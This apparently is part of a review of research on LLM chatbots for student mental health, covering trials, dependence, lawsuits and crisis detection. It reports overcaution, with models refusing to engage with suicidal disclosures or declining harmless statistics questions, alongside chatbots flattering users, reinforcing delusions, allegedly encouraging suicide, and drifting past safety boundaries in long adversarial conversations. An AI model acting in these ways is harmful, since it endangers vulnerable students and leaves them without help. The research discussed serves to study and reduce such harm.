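*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at a Romanian university in which students with mild symptoms attended group therapy and used an LLM chatbot between sessions. Depression and social anxiety decreased, but neither change was significant. Students liked the chatbot's availability and found it non-judgmental, though they wanted it to be more personal. Tulbure and colleagues recorded no adverse events or inappropriate replies. The pilot was very small, with 17 students in at least one of its analyses, and everyone received both treatments,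 so it can't show what the chatbot added to the group therapy.

These trials are too small for a null result to count as evidence that chatbots don't work. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, about what the pooled trials suggest, requires roughly 100 students in each group.

### A much larger trial, with people behind the app

The best comparison for scale is a trial of an app that isn't a chatbot. Michelle Newman of Pennsylvania State University and colleagues screened 39,194 students at 26 American universities and randomised 6,205 who had, or were at high risk of, anxiety, depression or an eating disorder (HealthDay, 2026). The trial compared referral to the care available on campus, which is what many universities already do, with a human-guided self-help app that taught CBT.

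Students offered the app were less likely to have a mental disorder at six weeks (odds ratio 0.80), six months (0.77) and two years (0.82). If 60% of the referred students still had a disorder at six weeks, a ratio of 0.80 would mean about 55% of those offered the app did, or one fewer student in every 18. The benefit to any one student was modest, but it lasted for two years, and no student chatbot trial has followed participants for nearly as long.

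By six months, 74% of students offered the app had used some form of service, compared with 30% of those who got only a referral. If the count includes the app itself, much of the gap may just reflect students opening something already on their phones, but 70% of referred students had used no service. One member of the research team disclosed ties to the digital mental health industry.

The trial can't show whether a chatbot would do as well without the human guidance. Kai also had clinicians in the background, so neither trial tested the software alone, and the results may not apply to a university that buys either program without the human support.

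## How these tools can harm students

Clinicians reviewed risky messages to Kai, and people guided the students in the American app trial, but most students who confide in an AI use ChatGPT or a similar product, with no one reviewing their messages or guiding them. Most research on harm concerns these general assistants and companion apps, so it may not apply to robots or to support chatbots built on a clinical programme. Researchers have run experiments on dependence and loneliness, but the evidence on other possible harms is mostly case reports and lawsuits.

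### Dependence

A chatbot that makes a student feel better within minutes, at any hour, gives her a good reason to come back. This becomes a problem if she starts to feel that she can't cope without it, or if it keeps her from learning to calm herself. Frequent use alone isn't dependence, because a student who does a CBT exercise with a chatbot every day may just be following the programme.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) of MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Participants rated their emotional dependence, which includes feeling that they needed the chatbot and distress at being separated from it, on a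 scale from 1 to 5.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished the study lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. The link with dependence was the strongest. But participants chose how long to talk, so an event during the study could have caused both longer use and worse outcomes, and adjusting for earlier scores can't correct for that. For example, a break-up in the second week might have led someone to talk to ChatGPT more and also made them lonelier.

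The conditions that the researchers did assign had mixed effects. At equal usage times, people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage disappeared among heavy users. People assigned to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, yet less dependent. The voices themselves led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, against 4.4 with text), so comparing only people with equal times partly undoes the random assignment and weakens these comparisons.

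Few participants can have been seriously dependent, because the average dependence score after a week was 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who spend three hours a night with a companion app. The participants were 40 years old on average, and 72% had never used a companion app. Those who had used one became more dependent on ChatGPT than the others did. Four of the eleven authors worked for OpenAI, which has an interest in the results.

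There is less evidence from students. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used the companion app Replika for over a month. Only one described feeling dependent on it for their mental health, but the survey used open-ended questions, and students who depend on an app may not recognise it or think to mention it.

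Most students probably don't use chatbots heavily enough for this to be a concern. None of the 73 Belgian students in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* talked to one about their mental health every day, and more than two-thirds did so rarely. Heavy users may be the students with the fewest alternatives, since the loneliest Kai users wrote roughly twice as much as the least lonely.

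Dependence can also involve a sense of duty. Fang and colleagues cite research in which Replika users came to feel that the app had needs and emotions they had to look after. Some users of Purrble, a toy that cannot speak, similarly felt guilty about neglecting it. A companion app can express needs in words, which may make them harder to ignore.

### Replacing human contact

Students may spend time with a chatbot that they would otherwise spend with other people. Chatbots are also easier company, because they don't cancel plans, get bored or need comforting in return. A student who is nervous around others could use one to avoid the situations she needs to practise, which researchers call displacement. But she could also use it to rehearse a difficult conversation and then have it, which they call stimulation.

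The most relevant experiment, *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), studied 296 students in their first semester at university. For two weeks, some texted daily with a randomly chosen first-year student they didn't know. Others texted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and a third group wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

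Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a summary from the University of British Columbia, where Li works. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Talking to the chatbot, Sam, was no better than journaling at reducing loneliness, although students reported less negative mood after talking to it than after writing.

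Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. But students were more likely to show care in return when they were talking to a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it. Epley, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), instead says that a chatbot doesn't give people the sense "of being known by another person". A simpler possibility is that two weeks of texting a fellow first-year, someone she might meet for coffee, could leave a student with a new friend.

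The experiment found no benefit from the chatbot, but it didn't show that the chatbot did harm. UBC's researchers acknowledge this and point out that university students have many chances to meet people. A chatbot might do more for someone who has no such chances. Still, a university that can fund only one loneliness programme should take the result seriously, because pairing students to text each other worked better and costs very little.

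Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a study by De Freitas that found a larger benefit, with AI companions reducing loneliness as much as talking to a person did. Both results may be right if the relief is brief. Someone could feel less lonely for an hour after a warm conversation but no less lonely two weeks later, just as the Cambridge students' moods rose after each session but not over the programme.

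None of this directly measures whether chatbots displace time with other people. In the MIT and OpenAI study by Fang and colleagues, participants socialised slightly less by the end of the four weeks but were also slightly less lonely. Every participant used a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could have caused both changes.

When Maples and colleagues asked students how Replika had affected their relationships with people, 23% described it stimulating those relationships, 8% described it displacing them, and 69% described neither, leaving aside a small group discussed below. One student said its advice had helped them handle stress in their relationship. Displacement may be underreported, because students can more easily notice a conversation they had because of Replika than a friendship they never made. The survey could also only reach people still on the app's mailing list, so it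 probably missed many who had left because they disliked it.

Most people who use AI companions still seem to prefer human company. In an American survey, Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 59% of users said they would rather talk with friends or family, although 31% considered an AI a friend. But students who prefer people may still turn to an AI if it is easier to reach. Nearly half of the Belgian students said it was easier to talk to a chatbot than to a real person.

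### Which comes first, the loneliness or the AI friend?

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries for a study published in November 2026. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, according to Gault. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it can't show whether AI friends make young people lonely.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 students are lonely, and that lonely students are twice as likely to try an AI friend (40% against 20%). Then 120 lonely students and 140 others try one. About 46% of the students who try an AI friend are lonely, compared with 24% of those who don't, even though the AI hasn't changed anyone's loneliness in this example.

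Loneliness could also lead students to use chatbots, or something else could cause both. A student who has just moved to a foreign city, for example, might be lonely and also have more free evenings in which to try a chatbot. Gallup's researchers acknowledge all three possibilities. They also found that young people who had online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship, but could not tell whether the AI supplemented human relationships or replaced them.

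In the survey, about 93% of young people had at least one strong in-person friendship. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium quality than as high or low. Nearly half of Australians with AI friends gave a high rating, compared with 12% in Poland. With differences this large, a result from one country's students may not hold in another.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months to see whether changes in chatbot use came before or after changes in loneliness. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of social chatbots later became lonelier. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but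 chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected.

This fits the idea that lonely people turn to chatbots and then become lonelier. But only one of the two measures supports the claim that chatbot use increases loneliness, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory. Even when loneliness increases after chatbot use, the chatbot may not be the cause. For example, a bereaved person might turn to a chatbot within days but feel most isolated months later, when their friends have stopped calling.

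HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes how a Finnish team looked for the same pattern by comparing Replika users' Reddit posts with those of similar people over time. The Replika users' posts became more focused on relationships, but also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. HIIT calls it one of the first causal, long-term studies of its kind. Matching similar users makes the comparison fairer, but it can't account for a private crisis that led someone to download the app. More signs of distress in posts can also mean that people have become more willing to talk about their troubles, as the Cambridge students' sessions suggest.

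Together, these studies give good evidence that lonely people seek out AI companions, and weaker evidence that the companions make them lonelier. There is even less evidence that a chatbot cures loneliness in students.

### Agreement with hopeless or false beliefs

A student who feels low might tell a chatbot that her housemates would be happier if she moved out. A supportive reply can acknowledge that this thought is painful, but it does harm if it also accepts the thought as true, because she may take that as a second opinion. A CBT therapist would ask what makes her think so, and whether any of her housemates have ever acted as if they liked having her around.

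Chatbots tend to agree with users partly because of how companies train them. People often give higher ratings to replies that take their side, and training on these ratings makes such replies more common. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering and agreeable, and traced the problem partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which chatbots mirrored the emotional tone of users' messages and tended to echo users' beliefs even when this made replies less factual. Long conversations can make this worse because the model bases each new reply on everything written so far, including its own earlier agreement.

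The most serious harm involves delusions, which are fixed false beliefs such as the conviction that strangers are sending coded messages. In *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026) cite case reports in which conversations with AI reinforced patients' delusions or led to unsafe decisions about their health. Case reports can't establish how often this happens or whether the patients would have become ill anyway, and Hudon and colleagues caution that they don't show AI to be an independent cause of mental illness.

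A milder but probably more common risk is that anxious students will repeatedly turn to a chatbot for reassurance. A student who is afraid that she has offended her tutor may ask whether her email sounded rude. The chatbot says no, and she relaxes briefly before asking about another sentence. Each answer may be accurate, but she never learns to tolerate the doubt. A friend would eventually get tired of the question and say so, while a chatbot will keep answering. Hudon and colleagues list reassurance seeking among the patterns that clinicians should ask patients about.

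Chatbots don't agree with everything, and much of their support points users towards other people. In the MIT and OpenAI study, software that classified ChatGPT's messages found that an average of 23% of its text replies reminded users of the value of human relationships. With the neutral voice, about 4% overlooked a user's distress and failed to suggest contacting someone. Those participants were mostly well, however, and half an hour a day was the most that any of them talked. None of the student trials described so far measured how often a chatbot went along with a hopeless belief, so nobody can say how common this is among students. (The Cambridge robot had the opposite tendency, since its instructions were to find a bright side.)

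### Putting off care

A student who feels calmer after talking to a chatbot may not book the counselling appointment she had planned. She loses nothing if her problem would have passed anyway, and someone else gets the appointment, but if she is developing severe depression or an eating disorder, the delay could seriously harm her.

Nobody seems to have measured whether chatbots delay students from seeing a professional. Kai users became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy, but stated intentions are a poor guide to whether people go without care they need. A direct test would compare how long students with worsening symptoms take to see a professional, with and without access to a chatbot.

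The Belgian survey suggests that many students don't use the chatbot as a substitute for treatment. Of the 73 students, 21 were in psychological treatment and another 21 had been in the past. Some said they used the chatbot in addition to professional help. These were psychology students, though, who may be unusually willing to see a therapist.

A more immediate concern is that therapists may not know their patients use chatbots. Of the 42 students with experience of treatment, 35 had not told their therapist or counsellor that they talked to AI. Some may have finished treatment before they first used a chatbot, and so had nothing to tell. But a therapist who doesn't know that a patient gets advice from ChatGPT can't correct it when it contradicts the treatment. Hudon and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask patients about their AI use when it seems relevant, including why they use it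 and how it affects their lives, without assuming that it is harmful.

### When the service disappears

A student who relies on a companion can lose it suddenly. A company may close the app, raise its price or replace the model with one that behaves differently, and a research robot usually goes back to the laboratory when the study ends. Woebot, one of the best-known support chatbots, shut down its app in June 2025. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT that August, some users said they had lost a friend, and OpenAI soon restored the old model for paying customers.

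These protests show that some people were upset, but not how many or for how long. Fang and colleagues used a scale that includes distress at separation, but they did not test what happens when someone loses access. They took their last measurements in the fourth week, and ChatGPT remained available afterwards.

The experiment with first-year students is somewhat reassuring. When it ended after two weeks, students who had texted with Sam, a carefully designed artificial friend, were less likely to continue than those who had texted with a person. Most of Sam's users were evidently willing to give it up. Someone who has confided in the same Replika character for two years might react very differently.

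Universities could reduce this risk at little cost by telling students from the start when a programme will end, letting them keep a copy of any exercises they found useful, and arranging a conversation with a staff member before the last session. Their contracts should require the supplier to give notice before closing the service or changing the model during term.

### Deaths, lawsuits and students who say a chatbot saved them

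In the Replika survey, 30 of the 1,006 students said, unprompted, that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that, at least once, it was "almost certainly" the only reason they had survived. These 30 students were more likely than the others to report depression (23% against 6%). Among them, 37% said Replika had stimulated their relationships with people, and 13% said it had displaced them.

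Such accounts deserve attention, but they can't show that Replika saved 30 lives. Nobody knows what these students would have done without it, and a survey of current users can't include anyone who died. Maples and colleagues call for more research because of selection bias. They also describe the outcome inconsistently, as halted suicidal thoughts in the paper's summary and as prevented attempts in its results.

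Replika also worked differently in late 2021, when the researchers collected their data. It combined generated text with a library of phrases based on scripts by clinical psychologists, and referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines. Those precautions may partly explain the positive results.

The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old recent graduate of Texas A&M University, sued OpenAI in November 2025 over his suicide that July. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and deepened his isolation from his family. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

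A more recent suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. His father alleges that it acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when his son expressed suicidal thoughts. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, announced this case and two others in October.

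A Canadian mother whose daughter died by suicide has also sued OpenAI, Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* appears to describe the same suit, in which the mother blames the chatbot's design.

All of these claims about ChatGPT's role are allegations, though the deaths themselves are undisputed. A complaint quotes only the messages one side selected, from what may be thousands. In an earlier case, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI denied responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if that is accurate, it wouldn't show that the rest of the conversation was safe.

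By 1 December 2026, a San Francisco judge was handling the case brought by Habib's father together with 32 others. The families say OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety when it designed ChatGPT. One of the main questions is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can argue that OpenAI is liable for a defective design without proving that the company was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from those stricter rules.

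Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. They also cite the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to build dependency. A court might accept the main allegation without deciding whether ChatGPT caused any particular death.

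Companion app companies have faced similar lawsuits. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle several cases brought by families, including one over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida. A settlement ends a case without a court deciding what caused the harm.

Neither the lawsuits nor the Replika survey can show whether chatbots make suicide more or less likely overall. Families sue after the worst outcomes, and surveys of app users mostly reach people who liked the app enough to keep it. With more than a billion people using AI, some will die by suicide after confiding in a chatbot even if it had no effect on them, and others will credit it with their survival. The lawsuits still matter because the chatbot conversations can reveal specific failures that a company could fix.

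### Why "no serious adverse events" is weak reassurance

Student trials could provide better evidence of harm, but many don't count it. Williams, Rhodes and colleagues reported adverse events for each group in their Purrble trial. The earlier Oxford study and the Cambridge robot study gave no count. Kian and colleagues quoted Blossom users who had left a session more upset, but didn't say how many there were.

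The term "serious adverse event" is also narrower than readers may expect. In clinical research it usually means a death, a threat to life, a hospital stay or a lasting disability. It would not normally apply if a student became more hopeless, stopped seeing her friends and dropped a course.

Even a careful count of zero leaves a lot of room for harm when the trial is small. Suppose that a tool seriously harms a proportion p of its users. The chance that a trial with n users sees no harm at all is:

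(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a count of zero, researchers set this chance at 5% and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small values of p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The result is a shortcut called the rule of three:

highest compatible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The Blossom trial had 38 students across its three groups. If researchers had looked for a particular harm in all 38 and found none, the true rate could still have been as high as about 8%. At a university where 500 students used the tool, that would be about 40 people. If the true rate were 5%, roughly one in seven trials of this size would find no cases.

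Larger trials can rule out lower rates of serious harm. About a third of the 995 students in the Kai trial used Kai, so finding no serious harm among them would put the upper limit on its rate at roughly 0.9%, or one user in 110. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 users with no cases of serious harm.

The rule also assumes that the participants resemble the people who will use the tool. The Blossom and Kai trials both screened out students at higher risk, although these students can use ChatGPT without any screening. The limits of 8% and 0.9% therefore can't be applied to them, and they may be more vulnerable to a careless reply.

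A trial's report of no harm is informative only if the researchers would have noticed harm when it occurred. A student who feels worse may stop answering questionnaires, and if researchers never contact her, they will not record the harm. They should therefore ask every participant, including those who drop out, the same questions about harm.

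## Recognising a student in danger and bringing in a person

When a student tells a chatbot that she wants to die, the software has to notice the message and reply sensibly, and then a person has to reach her. Counting harm at the end of a trial comes too late to help her. The steps involved run from the questions she answers at sign-up to a phone call some days later, and each can fail in a different way. For example, a detector that catches every case does not protect students if nobody reads its alerts over the weekend.

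Many tools do only part of what is needed to recognise a student in danger and bring in a person. Grando and Solomonides (2026) note in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, a briefing for the American Medical Informatics Association, that mental health chatbots typically run without a clinician involved in real time.

### Screening before the first conversation

The research team or counselling service should ask about suicidal thoughts before a student starts using the tool. The PHQ-9 questionnaire includes a question about them, but the GAD-7 doesn't, and neither does the PHQ-4, the four-question test that the Kai researchers used. A university that screens only for anxiety could therefore admit a suicidal student without knowing it.

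Shoshani and colleagues turned away acutely suicidal applicants, and staff phoned or emailed anyone whose answers were missing or unclear. The Blossom researchers used a depression score as their cut-off, which is simpler but can admit a suicidal student with few other symptoms.

A student who passes screening may still be in danger later, so the need to watch for it remains. Screening records only how she is on the day she answers, but the Kai programme lasted 12 weeks. She may also hide suicidal thoughts if admitting them would exclude her from the study, especially when it offers course credit or money.

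Excluding a student from a study because she is suicidal protects the study more than the student. If she reports suicidal thoughts on a screening form and receives only an automatic rejection, nobody has responded to what she disclosed. Whoever runs the screening should phone her. Researchers in the Purrble trial admitted young people at risk instead of excluding them, after making a safety plan with each one.

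Sign-up is also the best time to ask practical questions, such as where the student lives in term and vacation, which number reaches her at night, and whom she would want staff to contact in a crisis. These are harder to answer during an emergency.

### Keywords, classifiers and LLM judges

Once conversations begin, software has to pick out the few that suggest a student is in danger. Developers have three main methods, and the examples below show typical errors of each.

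| Method | How it works | What it may miss | What it may flag wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | Search for words and phrases on a list | "Everyone would be better off without me" | "This essay is killing me" |
| Trained classifier | Compares a message with examples that people have labelled | A hint that makes sense only after earlier messages | A student recalling a crisis from years ago |
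| LLM judge | Reads a conversation and follows a written instruction | Danger that the student never puts into words | The plot of a bleak novel |

Keyword rules are cheap, instant and easy to inspect, which makes them a useful backstop. A classifier handles new wording better, and developers can adjust how readily it raises an alert. An LLM judge can assess a whole conversation, but it is slower, costs more and may give different answers on different runs.

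*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how the newer methods work outside the laboratory. It audits 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a support chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors.

Ash has two separate protections. The LLM that talks to the user can recognise danger and suggest a crisis line. A fast classifier also checks the user's messages and passes suspicious ones to a second, slower LLM. If that LLM confirms the risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources, whatever the chatbot has said.

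For the audit, an LLM judge read each conversation four times and flagged 800 of them. The classifier system had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. The classifier system had therefore caught at most 85% of the real cases in this group, a figure that assumes all 456 were real. However, the chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed conversations. The other three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent.

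One user had taught Ash a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not flag the risk, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources. A classifier that processes one message at a time is unlikely to detect risk expressed in such a code.

The audit counted a conversation as a success if crisis resources appeared in it, but didn't measure whether anyone used them. It also covered only users who had agreed to share their data, who may differ from those who refused.

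### Most alerts will be false

A detector's sensitivity is the share of conversations with a student in danger that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other conversations that it does not flag. A detector can score well on both and still produce mostly false alarms, because acute danger is rare.

Suppose that students have 10,000 conversations with a chatbot and 50 of them involve acute risk. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity would give these results:

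| | Acute risk | No acute risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 45 | 199 | 244 |
| No alert | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |

The share of alerts that are real is:

45 ÷ (45 + 199) = 18%

So about one alert in five is real. Improving the specificity to 99.2% would cut the false alarms from 199 to about 80, and about one alert in three would then be real. The detector would still miss the same five conversations. Developers can usually catch some of these by making the detector more sensitive, but this raises the number of false alarms again.

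Slingshot faced this trade-off in its audit. In September 2025, clinicians reviewed 276 conversations that the judge had flagged in at least one of its four readings and the classifier had missed. They found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 231 of them. The clinicians could not sustain this workload, so for the December conversations the company required at least three flags out of four. That left 68 conversations to review, of which 33 were false alarms.

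Stamatis and colleagues also had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had classified them. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The judge had flagged all six and five others, so about 55% of its alerts were correct. This is better than in the example above, partly because the judge had a specificity of 99.2% and partly because the clinicians counted any suicidal thoughts or self-harm, acute or not. But with only six cases, the judge's true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

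If the 10,000 conversations took place in one month, staff would receive about eight alerts a day. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take 61 hours a month, well under half of one full-time job. But keeping one person on duty around the clock to receive them means covering 168 hours a week, which requires more than four full-time staff, even without allowing for illness and holidays. Universities could save a great deal by sharing a night service, since a reviewer covering a single campus would rarely have much to do.

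A false alarm can also hurt a student. She may be puzzled or even grateful if a counsellor sends her a private message asking how she is, but if the police knock on her door because she quoted a song lyric, she may never confide in anyone at the university again. When an alert comes in, a trained person should therefore read the conversation first. Some of the 199 students will be depressed or harming themselves without being in acute danger, and would still benefit from a call.

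False alarms wear down reviewers too. Someone who has dismissed four alerts in a row may skim the fifth. Mixing test cases with known answers into the alerts would show whether reviewers are still reading carefully.

### How current models reply

Until a person responds, the student has only the tool's reply. Leading models now handle the most obvious cases well. Stamatis and colleagues ran Ash and recent general-purpose models through two older safety tests, one of blatantly dangerous requests and one of attempts to trick a model into giving harmful information. All of them responded safely almost every time.

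A third test, which used prompts about suicide and self-harm from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, showed a clearer difference between the models. An LLM judge rated 0.4% of Ash's replies as harmful, compared with 8% to 44% for six general models. When the researchers added that the request was for a presentation, Ash's rate rose to 10%. Slingshot's own staff ran this comparison and tested the general models without the extra protections that companies add to their apps.

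Those protections make a large difference. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 30 questions about suicide in March 2026. They asked each question 100 times in the public app and 100 times through the programming interface (API) that developers use to build products. Clinicians had rated how dangerous a direct answer to each question would be.

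| Danger of a direct answer | Direct answers in the public app | Direct answers through the API |
|---|---|---|
| High | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Very high | 4.6% | 24.8% |

A university that builds a chatbot or robot on one of these models will normally use the API, so its developers can't assume the tool will respond as carefully as ChatGPT does on a student's phone. Cantor and colleagues tested the models without adding their own instructions, so a product with a good safety prompt would probably fall somewhere between the two columns. Companies have since released newer models, which developers should test in the same way.

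A direct answer can be the right one. When someone asked for advice about their own suicidal thoughts, the researchers counted a reply with a crisis line as direct and a refusal to discuss the subject as indirect. The refusal is worse, because a student who admits that she wants to die and reads that the chatbot can't help with this request may conclude that nobody can.

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested ways to stop eight models from refusing to engage with suicidal disclosures. Telling a model that a message expressed suicidal thoughts made it more likely to engage, but its replies were not reliably safer and sometimes seemed riskier. Giving it a response protocol written by clinicians reduced both refusals and risky replies. In six models whose inner workings could be inspected, the researchers also found signs that suicidal disclosures trigger the same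 refusal mechanism as harmful requests.

A model can also become less engaged without refusing to respond. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), 43 therapists and trainees assessed conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. The more signs of risk a user gave, the less likely the model was to invite them to keep talking, whereas clinicians are taught to do the opposite. The study tested only this model, which few students use.

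Indirect statements about suicide are harder for chatbots to recognise than direct ones. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests of general chatbots and companion apps, with a focus on under-18s. In one test, models responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time when a message only hinted at suicide, for example by combining bad news with a question that would be harmless on its own. Chatbots also struggled when warning signs were scattered across several messages. Companion apps did worse than general chatbots and rarely mentioned a crisis line unless the user asked for one.

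Too much caution also causes problems. A student writing an essay may want to know how many people die by suicide each year. Ash gave direct answers to only about 5% of very low-risk questions like this, while the GPT-5 models always answered them directly. Asking the student why she wants to know could start an important conversation, or it could just annoy her.

A model that replies safely at first may become unsafe later in a long conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that open models gave safe first replies 85% to 100% of the time, but that this did not reliably predict how they behaved later. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng (2026) held long mental health conversations with three leading models. The models overstepped a safety boundary after about nine exchanges on average when the pressure followed a fixed script, and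 after fewer than five when it adapted to their replies. Cheng thinks they overstep because they try to comfort the user.

Both studies applied pressure on purpose. A despairing student may apply similar pressure without meaning to, by returning to the same hopeless thought for an hour. Developers can test for this with simulated users. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes an automated test in which conversations run for up to 20 turns and the simulated users vary in how much danger they are in and how openly they say so. However, Stamatis and colleagues warn that simulated users tend to be more agreeable than real ones.

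### Who reads the alert

Kai has the most complete system for responding to students in danger of any tool in the student trials. Software screens each message for signs of acute distress, such as suicidal thoughts or severe hopelessness. If it finds any, it automatically sends crisis line details for the student's region. Licensed clinicians review flagged conversations in real time and can contact the student themselves. Reichman University also says that a human support team is available at all hours.

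This is a good design, but nobody has published evidence of how well it performs, and the people best placed to do so have ties to the company. The main text of the July report omits how many alerts there were, how many were real, how quickly clinicians responded and how often they contacted a student. The 329 Kai users sent an average of 221 messages each, or nearly 73,000 in total. If the software had wrongly flagged one message in 1,000, clinicians would have had about 73 false alarms to read.

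Slingshot published more figures but describes less human involvement. The clinicians in its audit read anonymised conversations after the event, so they could find faults in the system but could not contact anyone. Such an audit improves the tool for future users but can't replace a reviewer on duty.

Many commercial apps have no way to recognise a student in danger or bring in a person. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, reports that 48% of the commercial chatbots in one test failed to direct a suicidal user to emergency services. Zuromski and colleagues describe what seems to be the same test of 29 chatbots, and add that many of the chatbots that did offer emergency resources gave inaccurate details.

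### Do people use the helpline number?

Crisis lines help many people who contact them. Zuromski and colleagues cite research in which text-based services reduced distress in the short term, though there is too little evidence to say whether they reduce suicidal thoughts. All four authors work for Crisis Text Line, which runs such a service. Getting people from the chatbot to the crisis line is difficult.

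*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had used AI during a mental health crisis, 40% of them aged 18 to 25. More than half had never tried a helpline. Of the 25 or so who had, only three said they were often or always likely to use one. According to Zuromski and colleagues, none of those surveyed reported using a crisis line after a chatbot suggested it, and some found the suggestion distressing.

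The survey recruited people who had turned to AI, so it missed anyone who had called a helpline instead. Only four respondents described being actively suicidal at the time, and the others may reasonably have thought they didn't need a crisis line. Companies could settle the question by publishing how many users tap the helpline numbers their apps display, but Zuromski and colleagues found no public figures.

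More encouragingly, many respondents to the same survey took a positive step after talking to the AI, such as getting in touch with a friend. The paper therefore suggests designing chatbots to prepare people for a conversation with another person.

A chatbot could encourage a student to call a crisis line by asking what is stopping them. If the student fears that the counsellor will send an ambulance, for example, the chatbot could explain truthfully when the service does and doesn't call one, then gently repeat the suggestion to call. Zuromski and colleagues cite promising trials of this approach on other online platforms, but nobody has tested it in a chatbot.

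Another option is a warm handoff, in which the tool connects the student to a counsellor and stays in the conversation until someone answers. She doesn't have to copy a number, make a call and repeat her story to a stranger. This is also untested in chatbots. It will fail if no counsellor is free or if she closes the app while waiting, so the tool should also show her a number to call, and the reviewer should have her phone number from sign-up.

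The reviewer should stay responsible until another named person has agreed to take over. Forwarding an email to the counselling service doesn't count as a handover, because the email may go unread until morning.

### The next day and the next week

After Ash's classifier confirms a risk, it monitors the chatbot more strictly for up to five exchanges or until the session ends. This is reasonable for software, but a student can remain in danger after the conversation, so a person needs to check on them for much longer. According to Zuromski and colleagues, American suicide prevention guidance recommends keeping in contact with people at higher risk.

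The counsellor who makes this call should also ask the student about the chatbot. Hudon and colleagues suggest questions in five areas: how the person uses AI, why they use it, how attached they are to it, whether it affects their beliefs or safety, and how it affects their daily life. A student might say that she has gone back to the chatbot every night since the alert, or that its reply made her feel worse. Hudon and colleagues stress that their questions can't predict risk, so the counsellor still needs to do a normal suicide assessment.

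Staff should also contact students who were wrongly flagged if anyone has already approached them about the alert. A short explanation and an apology may be enough to keep their trust.

### Nights, vacations and students abroad

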